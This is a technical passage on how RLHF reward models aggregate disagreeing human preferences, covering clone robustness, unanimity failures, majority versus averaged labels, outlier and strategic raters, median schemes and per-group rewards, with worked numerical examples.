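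Some of this similarity arises simply because the answers respond to the same prompt. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeats the metaphor test with 15 newer models and looks at pairs of answers that express different ideas. The original study's same-prompt pairs passed the 0.8 threshold only two to three times as often as these pairs did. Two answers can therefore have similar embeddings even when their ideas differ, which is a problem for any method that uses embeddings to find duplicates.

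### Weighting responses by how distinct they are

Procaccia and colleagues turn insensitivity to near-duplicates into a formal condition. Let $r$ be the reward learned from one set of responses, and $r'$ the reward learned after adding a response $y'$ close to an existing response $y$. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that whenever $y'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $y$,

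$$|r'(y)-r'(y')| \le \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad |r'(z)-r(z)| \le \delta \;\text{ for every existing response } z$$

The condition assumes that the data show the true win rates both times. Standard Bradley–Terry training does not satisfy the condition, as the example with X, Y and Z proves.

Their remedy gives each response a weight $w(y)$, the share of the whole space of possible responses that lies closer to $y$ than to any other sampled response. The weighted loss is

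$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

where the last term, with a small positive $\lambda$, keeps the rewards finite. For example, if the space is a unit square and the responses lie at (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) gives the copy 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025. The other two weights barely move, to 0.34 and 0.24.

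The weighted fit ranks responses by $\sum_z w(z)P(y\succ z)$, which is a Borda score with different weights on the opponents. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if every rater's utilities for nearby responses are nearly equal and raters choose with Bradley–Terry noise. The example with A, B and C doesn't meet these conditions, because everyone picks B over C however similar the two are. If A has half the weight and B and C have a quarter each, B still ranks first, with a score of 0.575 to A's 0.55.

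Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions about romance got the highest average reward, but adding near-duplicates moved art into first place. With the weighted loss, the averages stayed roughly the same. They built this example to show the problem, and they say it doesn't indicate how common the problem is. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas a freshly generated response usually appears in only one. They suggest grouping similar responses first.

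Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance and space of possible responses. Weighting by volume gives every region of the space equal importance, so a bizarre response with no neighbours can get a large weight as an opponent in comparisons. Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, sets out general axioms for such weights, including symmetry, continuity and resistance to clones, but these also depend on a distance chosen beforehand.

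Another option is to change the voting rule. Two candidates are perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, as everyone does with B and C. Instant runoff and ranked pairs aren't affected by perfect clones, so both elect A with or without C. But *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) proves that with four or more candidates, this protection isn't guaranteed if even a tiny share of voters rank another candidate between the two. In data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and small deliberating groups, though, removing one of two candidates changed the result less often the closer they were to being perfect clones.

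### When one function has to fit every comparison

So far, every response has had its own freely chosen reward. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so it can score responses outside its training data, but changing one score also changes others.

If people agree and each response has its own reward, one set of rewards can match all the win rates, and with enough data the fitted rewards don't depend on which pairs raters see most often. If shared parameters rule out a perfect match, reducing the error on some pairs increases it on others, and the pairs seen more often have more influence on the fit. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this for DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons.

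In their example, the best response has a true reward of 3, a good one has 2 and a poor one has 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the best, good and poor responses probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, so it can't make the good response more likely without making the best one less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the good and the poor response, training raises $\theta$. The best response becomes the least likely of the three, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained policy. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, training makes $\theta$ negative and the best response becomes the most likely, although the good one becomes less likely than the poor one. Everyone in this example has the same preferences and the data are unlimited, so the results differ only because the mix of comparisons does.

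### Overruling a unanimous preference

When people disagree about some responses, shared parameters can cause training to rank a response below another that everyone likes less. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen with a linear reward, $r_\theta(y) = \langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle$, which is a sum of the features in $\phi(y)$ weighted by $\theta$. Training with a separate reward for each response avoids this problem because it ranks responses by Borda score, which respects unanimous preferences.

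Their theorem covers any training loss that sums $\ell\big(r_\theta(y^-)-r_\theta(y^+)\big)$ over people's choices, where a person preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. $\ell$ must fall below $\ell(0)$ somewhere, and it must be either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex. The logistic loss meets these conditions. For every such loss, there are sets of responses and people for which everyone prefers one response to another but the fitted reward ranks those two the other way around.

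A four-response version of their construction shows how this happens. Each response has two features, bluntness $x$ and detail $y$. Two thirds of people value a response at $x+y$, the rest value it at $-x$, and everyone picks the response they value more.

| Response | Bluntness | Detail | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0.81 |
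| B | 1 | 10 | 11 | −1 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Everyone prefers D to C. But when each pair counts equally, the reward that minimizes the logistic loss is $0.213x + 0.038y$, which ranks C above D.

The model wrongly ranks C above D because people disagree about the other pairs. A and B have about 10 units more detail than C and D, but only two thirds of people prefer them. That corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.7, so the weight on detail has to be small. D's extra 0.2 units of detail then add 0.008 to its reward, while its lower bluntness subtracts 0.021. If the weight on bluntness stayed the same, ranking D above C would require a weight on detail of at least 0.107. The model would then predict that 78% of people prefer B to C and 82% prefer A to C, when the true figure is 67% for both. Those errors would worsen the fit more than ranking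 C and D correctly would improve it.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. Disagreement keeps the weights in $\theta$ from growing, and comparisons that are frequent or involve large feature differences most influence how the budget is used. They show that a developer who caps the length of $\theta$ can also reverse a single rater's preference.

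The failure may matter little with thousands of raters, because they rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on judgments guided by such a list. A response could then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. But these are worst-case constructions, and Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical. The results don't show how often this happens in trained reward models.

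### Larger models and better-balanced data

A more flexible reward function would fix the four-response example, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward function is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. In their construction for polynomials, the number of responses grows with the degree, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

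A more flexible reward model also exposes more disagreement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from embeddings that treat different responses as identical, and the other from preferences that no single score can fit. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. If the embedding can't distinguish X from Z, the model has to predict 50% for that pair. An embedding that separates all three removes this error, but no set of rewards can reproduce the cycle. In experiments with data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest for embeddings of intermediate size. A finer embedding can always reproduce a coarser one's predictions, so the higher loss at large sizes presumably comes from limits of training.

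Changing the data can help more reliably. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, when at least two voters differ, linear rewards respect unanimity if the feature differences between compared responses have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Developers can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length, which is enough to rank D above C again in the example. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting or new comparisons. Even coverage isn't sufficient if the lengths vary. When both conditions hold, the fit can still contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

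### Why one label per pair changes the result

Preference training works well in practice despite these failures. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, suggest this is because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They prove that if exactly one person labels each pair of a prompt's responses, the fitted reward ranks first any response that wins all its comparisons. If the labels also form a consistent ranking, the reward recovers all of it. With one label per pair, every win rate is 0 or 1, so the Borda score counts wins and gives no extra weight to large margins.

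But the theorem applies to the recorded labels, which may not match what most people prefer. In the 60/40 population from the start of this section, suppose a different random person labels each of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. B wins both with probability 40%, since everyone prefers it to C. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. So B is still the more likely winner, even though a majority prefers A. If one person labels all three pairs, the fit matches that person's ranking, and A wins 60% of the time.

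Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental" and warn that it can disappear when developers collect several labels per pair. Their proof also gives every response its own reward, whereas a real reward model shares parameters across prompts. It therefore blends labels that different people gave to similar responses, and the averaging returns even when each pair has only one label.

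## Majority labels, medians and outlier raters

When three people label the same pair of responses and one disagrees, developers can put all three labels into the loss or keep only the majority label. Majority voting applies a cut-off at one half before the averaging in the logistic loss. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), it is the standard way to train reward models on labels from several annotators. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent projects use it deliberately and treat the losing labels as noise.

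### Voting before fitting

To find out which voting rule this produces, replace the win rate $P(y\succ z)$ with the majority's verdict $M(y,z)$, which is 1 if more than half of people prefer $y$, 0 if fewer than half do, and ½ for a tie. The argument that links the logistic loss to the Borda score works for any set of win rates, so it also works for these. The fitted reward now ranks responses by

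$$C(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[M(y,z)\big]$$

which is the share of majority contests that $y$ wins. This is the Copeland rule. It counts a win by 51% the same as a win by 99%.

Copeland and Borda can pick different winners from the same people. In the population where 60% rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A, the Borda score put B first because everyone preferred B to its own paraphrase C. With majority labels, A comes first because it wins both its contests. Duplicates can still change the winner when voting comes first. In the other earlier population, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so each response wins one contest and the three tie. If an exact copy of Z is added, Y comes first with two wins. Each copy of Z has one and a half, counting their tie with each other as half a win, and X still has one.

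Voting first also means the size of a reward gap no longer reflects how many people agree. If the majority labels form a consistent ranking, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so their final size depends on the penalty on large rewards and when training stops.

Real panels are small, so their votes only approximate the majority's verdict. In the earlier population with an 80% majority for B and a 20% minority with more at stake, A had a win rate $p$ of 0.415. A panel of three independent raters picks A if at least two of them do, which has probability

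$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.373$$

Larger panels pick A less often, and training turns the difference into a much stronger preference for B:

| Raters per panel | Chance that the label is A | Fitted gap | How often the policy gives B for each A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.415 | −0.34 | 31 |
| 3 | 0.373 | −0.52 | 178 |
| 5 | 0.343 | −0.65 | about 660 |
| 101 | 0.04 | −3.1 | over 10 trillion |

(The table assumes many pairs of this kind, a new panel for each, equal starting odds and a KL weight $\gamma$ of 0.1.)

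A has the higher average utility in this population, so collecting more labels per pair makes the result worse. In a population that shares one view, more labels improve the result. If each rater picks the better response 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a panel of three is right 65% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 about 98%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and it is the main argument for majority labels.

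Majority labels can also fix the unanimity failure from the last section, where a linear reward ranked C above D although everyone preferred D. In that example, two thirds of people valued a response at the sum of its features, so their preferences determine every majority label. One linear reward can reproduce all of those labels, so with enough training D ends up above C. However, Ge and colleagues prove that no linear method that uses only majority labels can respect unanimity in every case. Sometimes no linear reward fits all the labels, so the method must violate some of them, and the labels don't record which preferences were unanimous. Their rule, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, respects both unanimous preferences and any set of majority preferences that a linear reward can reproduce. It ranks responses by majority contests won, but considers only rankings that contradict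 no unanimous preference, so developers who use it have to keep the original votes.

### What models learn from split votes

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of them. The test set contains 950 posts with split labels. In 405 of these (42.6%), nobody chose "normal", so the annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

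The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model, to classify the posts. One learned from majority labels. Another learned from the share of annotators who chose each label, which amounts to averaging the loss over the annotators. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the outputs at the end.

| Training | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on split posts | Average confidence in wrong answers on hate/offensive splits |
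|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Shares of labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

The first two rows compare taking a majority vote before computing the loss with averaging over raters inside it. The order made almost no difference to accuracy, which makes sense because the most popular label in a two-to-one split is the same either way. The order mostly affects confidence, because majority labels train the model to be as confident about a contested post as about an uncontested one.

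Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't fix the problem and that annotation has to change, for example by using a graded scale of harm. The accuracy figures are weak support for that because they measure agreement with the majority label. When annotators split two to one on a post, a prediction that matches the third annotator's label counts as an error. A model that represented minority annotators better could easily score lower.

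There is better evidence that the disagreements are real. HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed on these hate/offensive splits, at least half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Annotators who read a post carelessly would be unlikely to do that. Still, with only three labels per post, nobody can tell whether a particular dissenter had a different threshold or made a mistake, as the researchers acknowledge.

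This was a test of classifiers, and Muhumuza and colleagues present the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis. *Diverging Preferences* gives some direct evidence for it. The study found that reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were substantially divided as when they agreed. This held for Bradley–Terry models and for models trained to predict ratings from 1 to 5. The policy stage then optimises just as hard for a response chosen by a bare majority as for one chosen by every annotator.

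A vote can also hide agreement. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians whether answers to locally sensitive questions were acceptable. Three participants judged the three answers to each of 107 prompts and could accept any number of them. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, meaning that two or more of the three participants accepted them. If developers keep only the most accepted answer, they lose the other answers that most participants accepted. The answer in the third position was the single winner on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

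The 79% figure is weaker evidence about Malaysian culture than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that people often accept several answers when the form lets them, which a forced choice between two answers can't record.

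### How much each rater counts

Raters seldom do equal amounts of work. The usual loss adds up comparisons, so someone who completes ten times as many has ten times the weight. The alternative is to average within each person first. If rater $i$ supplies $n_i$ comparisons with losses $\ell_{ij}$, and there are $k$ raters, the two objectives are

$$\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \ell_{ij}}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1k\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j \ell_{ij}$$

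Suppose nine raters each compare 50 similar pairs and pick the A-type response 80% of the time, while a tenth rater compares 500 and always picks B. Weighting every comparison equally gives A a win rate of 38% and a fitted gap of −0.49, but weighting every rater equally gives 72% and +0.94.

Pooling by person makes the estimate noisier, though it sounds fairer. Each rater gets the same weight, so two careless clicks from one can count as much as 500 comparisons from another. Pooling this way also doesn't make the raters representative. If 90% of them are young graduates, young graduates still get 90% of the weight.

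The two ways of pooling can give very different results on the same data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for raters who contradicted themselves in PRISM, a dataset of ratings that about 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to chatbot responses. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale. By that definition, 20% of all pairs were inconsistent, but the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. The pooled figure gives more weight to people with many similar pairs, who must have been more consistent than the rest. In PluriHarms, a second dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, nearly everyone rated the same seven pairs of similar prompts, and the two figures are almost equal (36% and 37%).

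Some of the contradictions are hard to explain as considered opinions. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Removing such raters sets their weight to zero, which can shift the average in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half raises the average harm score. When Ghafouri and colleagues applied a routine quality filter that removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority label for whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

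It is less clear whether the new labels are better. Someone who gives every prompt 100 points never contradicts themselves, so a consistency filter favours raters who call everything harmful, which may explain part of the 13-point difference. The researchers found that demographic and ideological traits explained little of the inconsistency, which is some reassurance that the filter doesn't remove a particular social group. They leave open whether filtering improves the trained reward model.

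### The pull of a single comparison

A rater who can't add comparisons gains little influence by expressing stronger preferences, because the logistic loss limits the pull of each comparison. If $g$ is the reward of the response the rater chose minus the reward of the one they rejected, the pull is $1-\sigma(g)$, the rate from the Borda derivation, which lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.993 when the rejected response's reward is higher by 5, and just under 1 when it is higher by 50. Squared error on numerical scores has no such limit unless the rating scale has a maximum. If the model predicts 0, a reported utility of 600 has a hundred times the pull of a reported 6.

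A malicious rater therefore gains more from submitting many false labels. If 1,000 honest comparisons favour A by 600 to 400, then 201 false ones put B ahead, about a sixth of the new total. Taking a majority vote within panels first doesn't raise this threshold if the false labels are spread evenly, because panels tend to favour whichever response has more than half of all the labels. Panel voting also helps a rater who can target closely split panels, since changing one majority vote in a two-to-one split reverses the panel's label.

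A rater's influence also depends on which pairs they label. The limit of 1 applies to a label's pull on the gap in reward. When responses share features, the label's pull on a feature's weight is that pull multiplied by how much the two responses differ in the feature. In the four-response example, A and D differ by 9.8 units of detail, while D and C differ by 0.2. When the model is undecided on both pairs, one label on the first moves the weight on detail 49 times as far as one label on the second. A rater who can choose which pairs to label, or write the prompts, can look for pairs like the first. In multi-round training, early labels can also affect which responses later raters see. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes this difference from elections, where the candidates don't change during voting.

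The logistic loss is only partly robust, because a label that contradicts a confident model keeps nearly its full pull. An and colleagues propose a loss in which that pull fades. In simplified form, a label contributes

$$-\tanh\big(b\,(\sigma(g)-\tfrac12)\big) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,g^2$$

where $b$ sets how steeply the curve rises and $\lambda$ is a small penalty that keeps the gap finite. With $b=1$, and leaving the penalty aside, a label that contradicts a gap of 5 has about 2% of the pull that it has when the model is undecided. Under the logistic loss it has twice as much pull as when the model is undecided. A few false labels on a settled question then do little damage, and a few sincere objections have equally little effect.

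An and colleagues designed this loss to imitate Copeland without a vote on the labels. It matches Copeland exactly on the direction of a single pair, but not on several pairs at once. When the curve is steep enough to act as a step, each pair contributes in proportion to its margin of victory, and the best ranking is the one that agrees with the most individual votes. This is Kemeny's rule, which differs from Copeland but also ranks a response first if it wins all its majority contests.

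### Means and medians of raters

If each rater has made enough comparisons, developers can estimate each person's reward gap separately and then combine the estimates. Suppose nine raters have a gap of −1 between A and B and the tenth has +50. The mean is 4.1, so one person outweighs nine. The median is −1, and it would still be −1 if the tenth rater's gap were 5,000. A single rater can move the mean by any amount, but moving the median arbitrarily far requires control of at least half of the raters.

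An honest rater can also be extreme. The natural estimate of a person's gap is the logarithm of their odds of picking A, which is 2.9 for someone who picks A in 19 of 20 comparisons and infinite for someone who picks A all 20 times. Developers have to add a penalty to get a finite number, and if the penalty is weak, the mean mostly reflects the perfectly consistent raters. The median hardly depends on the penalty, as long as fewer than half of the raters are that consistent in the same direction.

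But the median discounts a minority in the same way that it discounts outliers. If eight raters have a gap of −1 and two have a sincere gap of +6, the mean is +0.4 and the median is −1. The median would be −1 whether those two raters, 20% of the group, were slightly annoyed or in danger. The median is below zero whenever more than half of the raters prefer B, so for a single pair it always agrees with a majority vote.

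A compromise is to cap each person's gap before averaging. With a cap of 5, the first group's mean becomes −0.4 and the second group's becomes +0.2, so the outlier no longer decides the result but the minority still does. Any cap between 4 and 9 has the same effect. With real raters, nobody knows in advance which large gaps are sincere, so the choice of cap is a judgment about how much one person may count. Dropping the highest and lowest estimates instead of capping removes half of the minority in the second group and makes that group's mean −0.125.

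### Raters who misreport on purpose

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what happens when raters choose their answers to get the policy they want. In their model, each of $k$ raters has a linear reward over known features and labels $n$ comparisons. The goal is to maximize average utility. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain on average by answering dishonestly, whatever the other raters report.

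Methods that maximise average utility let a rater gain by misreporting their preferences, as an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues shows. Response A has half a unit of each of two features. Response B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. If both are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so A wins and rater 1 gets 0.5. If rater 1 instead pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's reported total drops to 0.5, B wins, and rater 1 gets 0.75 while rater 2 gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that in the worst case a single strategic rater can push average utility close to zero when nearly the maximum was available. In their proof, the rater does this by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

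They prove that any method that rules out such lies completely (a strategyproof method) achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility, where $k$ is the number of raters. The proof treats the training method as a voting rule and uses a classic theorem from social choice, which says that a strategyproof voting rule either follows one voter or chooses between two options fixed in advance. Suppose each rater has a favourite response worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise response is worth 0.99 to everyone. A method that follows one rater picks that rater's favourite, for an average utility of $1/k$. With 100 raters that is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the compromise. If the method instead chooses between two fixed responses, both might be worthless.

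This bound is for the worst case, and it allows no incentive to lie at all. Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by adding assumptions and tolerating a small incentive. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. For each rater, estimate the weights that best explain their choices (the maximum-likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the rater's true weights.
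3. Take the median of the raters' weights separately for each feature, for every combination of weights that the regions allow.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

With a single feature, a median discourages lying because someone whose weight is already above the median can exaggerate as much as they like without moving it. They can move the median only by reporting a weight below it, which pushes the result away from what they want.

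With several features, this argument can fail because a rater might misreport one feature to affect a trade-off with another, as rater 1 did above. So the researchers assume that the policies can set the average level of each feature independently, within a fixed range. The best policy then raises or lowers each feature according to the sign of its median weight, so raters in effect vote on each feature separately. Independence is a strong assumption for language, where length and detail, for example, tend to rise together.

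With $d$ features, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa_i\sqrt{d/n} \qquad\qquad \text{loss of average utility} \lesssim \sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{d/n}$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is large when rater $i$'s comparisons provide little information about some policy that training could produce, and $\kappa^*$ is the corresponding number for the best policy, for the rater whose data cover it worst. Both guarantees improve as raters label more comparisons. But the last term also grows with the number of raters $k$, so doubling $k$ requires four times as many comparisons from each rater to keep that term the same. Each visitor to a site like LM Arena casts far too few votes for this.

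The term $\sqrt{d/k}$ measures what is lost by using a median when the goal is an average. It shrinks only because, in the proof, the median approaches the mean as more raters join, which happens when people's weights are spread symmetrically. In the 80/20 population, the median and the mean stay on opposite sides of zero however many raters there are. The method therefore protects against an exaggerating rater by assuming that the population has no minority of the kind a median overlooks.

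Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, prove that a median scheme is not truthful in their model. This is consistent with the median being truthful in other settings, because the raters here want something different. In each of many training rounds, they report a probability that one response is better than the other. They want as much weight in the system as possible over time and don't care what the policy does. A median scheme gives all the weight to the rater whose report is the median, so every rater tries to report the median. In equilibrium they all report the same number, which may be unrelated to what any of them believes.

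Their model also has a right answer. After each round, customers try the responses and the system observes which one they preferred. This makes it possible to reweight raters by accuracy. If $\hat p_i$ is a rater's report and $p$ is the outcome (1 or 0), the rater's weight changes by

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i\Big(1-\alpha\,\overline{(\hat p_i-p)^2}\Big)$$

where the bar is an average over the round's comparisons and $\alpha$ sets the speed. Squared error rewards honesty. Someone who believes that A will win with probability 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.30 if they report 1. Hao and Duan prove that honest reports are optimal, and that the system's average error per round approaches that of the best single rater. With a plain average or a median, the shortfall per round never disappears. Their simulations used randomly generated preferences, so they illustrate the theorem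 without testing how real raters behave.

Accuracy weighting penalizes raters who report their own preferences. Suppose 80% of customers prefer B to A. A rater who gives A a probability of 0.2 has an expected error of 0.16. A rater who sincerely prefers A and reports 1 has an expected error of 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the first rater has about 27 times the weight of the second after 100 rounds. That is reasonable if the task is to predict what customers will choose. If the raters are there to represent people, the weighting leaves the fifth who prefer A with little influence because they are in the minority.

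### When disagreement is noise

Whether to take a vote, a median or an average depends on why developers ask raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles raters can have.

In the extension model, raters apply the developers' own judgment to more cases than the developers have time for. A rater who departs from that judgment has made a mistake, so disagreement is noise, a majority label is usually fine, and there is nothing wrong with dropping an outlier. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT project in this category. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when they hired contractors.

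In the evidence model, raters know something that the developers don't, and how to treat a split depends on what that knowledge is about. If the question is whether an answer gets a drug dose right, there is one correct verdict, and Condorcet's argument supports a majority label. Weighting raters by expertise or past accuracy also makes sense. If the question is whether a community would find a joke offensive, the share of raters who say yes is the answer, and rounding 60% up to "yes" makes the data less accurate. Coyne recommends keeping the percentage here. The hate/offensive splits in HateXplain seem to come from the second kind of question, although the dataset treats them as if they came from the first.

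In the authority model, raters have a say because they represent the public, as a jury or small legislature does. Their judgments therefore count even when the developers disagree, and developers can't dismiss dissent as error. Majority rule may still be legitimate here. Coyne gives the usual defence that people who lose one vote have other chances to win. That defence is weak for a group that loses on every prompt for the same reason, and Coyne allows that the authority model may call for giving such groups extra weight. The model also requires a random or representative sample of raters. Pooling by comparison would undo that sampling, because raters who label more comparisons would get more votes.

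Many developers mix these roles without noticing. Coyne's examples include recruiting a varied group of raters to capture different kinds of harm and then averaging their ratings, which hides the differences, and removing raters who disagree with the developers when the aim was to learn community standards. Instructions are also often ambiguous. A contractor told to ensure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own view, so some disagreement comes from raters answering different questions.

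The three models don't cover raters who have no view at all, a possibility that worries Ghafouri and colleagues. In PRISM they found 44 cases where the same person had scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these, such as the greeting, the content gave no basis for a stable preference. Such disagreement is noise under any of Coyne's models. Developers can detect it by asking the same person again, but not by taking a vote among different people. If a dissenting rater gives the same answer the second time, carelessness becomes a much less likely explanation. Asking again still can't distinguish different values from a different reading of the question, since someone who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will do so consistently.

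Coyne mainly recommends splitting the rating task into parts rather than looking for one procedure for everything. For the same response, pharmacists could decide by majority vote whether the dose is right, and a representative sample could give the percentage who find the tone insulting.

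## Learning each group's reward first and combining afterwards

Developers who know which rater made each comparison can move the average past the sigmoid. They fit a separate reward for each person or group, using only that group's choices, and average the rewards afterwards. In the 80/20 population, inverting the sigmoid for each group's win rate recovers the gaps of −1 and +6, and weighting them by group size gives

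$$\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\sigma^{-1}\big(\sigma(\beta\Delta_i)\big)\Big] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_i[\Delta_i] = 0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times 6 = +0.40$$

with $\beta = 1$. A now comes out ahead, whereas pooling the choices put B ahead.

This is easier in the example than in practice because the example has two known groups, plenty of data on both and a common unit of utility. Developers of real systems have to find the groups, fit a reward to each, put the rewards on one scale and choose a rule for combining them.

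### Finding the groups

This method can't be used on many datasets. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that developers typically don't keep rater identifiers, and that anonymous single comparisons can't reveal average utility.

With identifiers, developers can group raters by demographics or infer groups from their choices. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) infer the groups by alternating between two steps. They assign each person to whichever of several reward models gives that person's choices the highest probability, then refit each model on the choices of the people assigned to it. In a test with 60 users from two groups, the procedure sorted everyone correctly by the fourth round. But GPT-4 simulated the users from written descriptions of what each group liked, and the researchers fixed the number of groups at two.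 *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that such methods need stable, coherent groups, which real users may not form.

Grouping people by the wrong trait brings the original problem back. If developers split the 80/20 population by age and both age groups contain the same 80/20 mix, each group's fitted gap is −0.34, and so is the average of the two gaps.

### Fitting a reward to little data

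Smaller groups mix fewer conflicting preferences but leave less data for each model. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons of similar pairs, its win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the whole dataset. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Its method learns a common set of features from everyone's comparisons and a short list of weights for each person, so a newcomer needs to supply only enough data to estimate the weights.

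Training a minority's reward model on data from the majority can also teach it the majority's preferences. *PAFO* (2026) reports that even a personalised reward model tends to learn these preferences when trained on everyone's data, so it trains a copy further on the minority's comparisons. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses a general reward model to choose the minority's training data. It drops the pairs on which the minority agrees with the general model, and gives less weight to strong disagreements in case they make the minority's model "overly biased". Giving them less weight may make the fit more stable, but strong disagreements are also the main reason to have a separate model.

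### Putting the rewards on one scale

Perfectly fitted rewards still have no natural zero, because adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't change that person's choices. To see why this matters, take the earlier pair of responses in which $y$ gives everyone 2, while $y'$ gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The table changes only the numbers for the half who prefer $y$, and the product has one factor for each half:

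| Their rewards for $y$ and $y'$ | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | tie | $y$ (4 to 3) | $y$ (2 to 1) |
| 7 and 6 (5 added) | tie | $y'$ (18 to 14) | $y'$ (3 to 2) |
| 6 and 3 (tripled) | $y$ (4 to 3) | $y$ (12 to 9) | $y'$ (3 to 2) |

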